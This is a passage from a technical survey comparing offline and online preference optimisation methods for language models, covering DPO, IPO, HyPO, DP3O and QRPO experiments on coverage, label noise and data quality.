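Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on general chat |
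| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies rank pairs less accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation among offline policies |
| The loss contrasts two responses | Train only on the preferred response in each pair | Gap remained, except on general chat |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

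The test of coverage is the most relevant to importance sampling. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling the pairs changes only when the policy trains on each one, yet it removed most of the online run's advantage, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm. A policy therefore seems to learn most from pairs that resemble its current outputs, which are the pairs importance weights are meant to favour.

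The order of the data mattered much less when the policy trained only on preferred responses, and shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training over the range of KL divergence the runs reached. Much of the harm from outdated pairs may therefore come from lowering the probability of rejected responses that the policy no longer generates. This would fit the squeezing effect, though Tang and colleagues did not test that link.

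IPO's theory doesn't guarantee an improvement over the policy that wrote the data, although they read it as predicting one and so consider the failure of high-quality data a conflict with the theory. IPO's optimum balances win rate against KL divergence from the reference model, and can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this is about 22,000, which is too little to make a response common if the reference model almost never writes it. In a further test, pairs with at least one response from the supervised model worked better than pairs from two later, stronger policies.

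### Why offline training needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason for the gap. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage. This means that, under every policy that training could produce, the probability of any response is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

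Their counterexample again has three responses, of which the reference model covers only y₁ and y₂. Unlike earlier examples, it requires the implicit rewards themselves to be nearly correct, not just their differences. Suppose the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.1 too low and β is 0.1. The policy then gives each e^(−1), or 37%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 63% goes to y₃, and the KL divergence is infinite.

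A language model would give y₃ a nonzero probability. If that probability were one in a million and the true rewards of y₁ and y₂ were zero, the divergence would be about 8 nats instead of infinite. The policy would still generate y₃ 63% of the time, and the error would barely affect an average over the reference model's responses.

RLHF avoids this outcome if its reward model has bounded outputs. When no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Within that limit, a policy could still always write a single response, making it up to e^20 (about 490 million) times as likely as under the reference policy. The theorem therefore shows a difference between the two methods but does not guarantee that RLHF will work well. Song and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty can give a useful guarantee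 based on single-policy concentrability.

### A hybrid with unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues designed Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) to give DPO the missing restraint. It minimises

L_DPO + λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

HyPO's DPO term uses stored preference pairs, and its KL term uses fresh responses from the policy. These responses need no labels because the KL penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. This means HyPO needs neither an annotator nor a reward model, although generating the responses takes time. A 2026 method by Yuan and colleagues, also called HyPO, is unrelated. It changes the reference margin in DPO and uses no fresh samples.

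HyPO can correct a fault that importance weights do not. In the earlier example where B beats A and C never appears, HyPO would often sample C from the displaced policy and lower C's probability. The KL penalty is 0.44λ for the displaced policy and 0.04λ for the policy that preserves the total probability of A and B.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch with three random seeds, using GPT-4 as the judge:

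| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the win rate and reduced drift, though its win rates were still below those reported for PPO in a similar setup. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. HyPO also drifted less than DPO in a five-epoch test, but Song and colleagues plotted only KL divergence for that test, so it does not show whether quality was maintained.

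### Is the preference model the missing ingredient?

Online training often adds a separate preference model as well as fresh responses. A preference model fitted to the stored pairs contains no information that the pairs lack, but Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that it extracts the information more reliably than DPO does.

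Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia models on dialogue pairs from HH, labelled by a gold reward model. An explicit preference model with the same starting point and optimisation settings as DPO estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of several generated responses. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise the flipped labels but the explicit model could not, because it adds only one linear layer to the network and is therefore less able to fit noise.

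Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), transfers the explicit model's estimates to the policy without generating any responses. It replaces DPO's target of 100% for the preferred response with

α + (1 − α) · p̂

where p̂ is the probability that the explicit model gives to the human choice. If p̂ is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The loss is then lowest at an implicit reward gap of log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, so the pair no longer pushes the policy to widen the gap indefinitely. DP3O does not, however, constrain unseen responses any more than DPO does.

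Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when some labels are wrong. The table gives the average of each method's win rates against the base model and against the preferred responses in the dataset, as judged by the gold model. The training times are for the runs without added noise.

| Method | No added noise | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
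| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Without noise, DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but DP3O closed only half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Fresh responses may account for the other half. DP3O did worse when the probabilities came from an implicit model instead of the explicit one, which is evidence that the explicit model matters.

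Fresh data can make results worse when the preference labels are noisy. In the runs with 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% and then 11.3%. Its final gold reward was 1.5 points below the supervised model's, while offline DPO's stayed slightly above that level. Each round trained the policy on new responses chosen by a preference model that was often wrong.

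### Quality and source of the responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to sort the available responses to each prompt into five quality levels. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the preferred response from low to best quality increased the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, changing the quality of the rejected response kept the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

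Training on the model's own responses helped more when the preferred responses were good. In that case, replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the preferred responses were poor, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

Pan and colleagues also tested a form of online DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the policy writes only the rejected ones. They show that for small β, this method's gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a KL penalty. In the UltraFeedback experiment, it scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning alone, so fresh samples added little when used only as rejected responses.

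These findings seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who gained little from pairs written by a strong policy. But in their tests, both responses came from the strong policy, so neither resembled what the policy in training would write. Their policies were also about a tenth of the size and may have been less able to learn from unfamiliar text. Neither study varied these factors together, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

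A wider comparison suggests that the best data source depends on how good the stored responses are relative to the model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with four methods, including DPO and their own method, QRPO. They tested each method in six settings, which combined two starting points with three data sources. Training started from either the initial model or the model after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The data were one of three kinds: stored responses, the best and worst of six new samples, or a random pair of new samples. The new samples came from the model at the start of training and were not updated as the policy changed.

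Most methods did best with the stored data on Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model, but with new samples on UltraFeedback, whose responses were weaker than the models' own. The difference in quality also showed in supervised fine-tuning alone, which raised Llama's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% on Magpie-Air but lowered it to 9.8% on UltraFeedback.

The strength of the KL penalty, β, also mattered. In tests of QRPO on Magpie-Air, new samples worked better than stored responses at β = 0.1, but the highest reward overall came from stored responses at β = 0.003. Matrenok and colleagues warn that such a weak penalty suits narrow tasks but would be unstable in a large training pipeline.

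### What reweighting cannot supply

The shuffling experiment suggests that reducing the influence of outdated pairs is worthwhile, and importance weights can do this. But they cannot provide labels for responses that were never sampled.

Pan and colleagues go further, with a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the data do not cover it. This can't hold exactly for a language model, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which this sharing can help. Three responses lie along a line in the model's feature space, with y₂ halfway between y₁ and y₃, and each starts with a probability of one third. If y₂ is preferred to y₁ in the data, training moves the policy along the line towards y₃. After a large enough step, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the policy mostly produces y₃,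 which appears in no comparison, and the preferred response, y₂, has become less likely.

If quality keeps improving along the line, y₃ is the best response and DPO has found it without a label, but if y₃ is gibberish, the same update is harmful. HyPO's penalty would limit the probability of y₃ in either case. A proxy preference model trained on the same pairs could score y₃, but only by extrapolating from y₁ and y₂, so it might make the same mistake as the policy. Distinguishing the two cases requires a new comparison involving y₃, from a person or from a judge with knowledge that isn't in the stored pairs.
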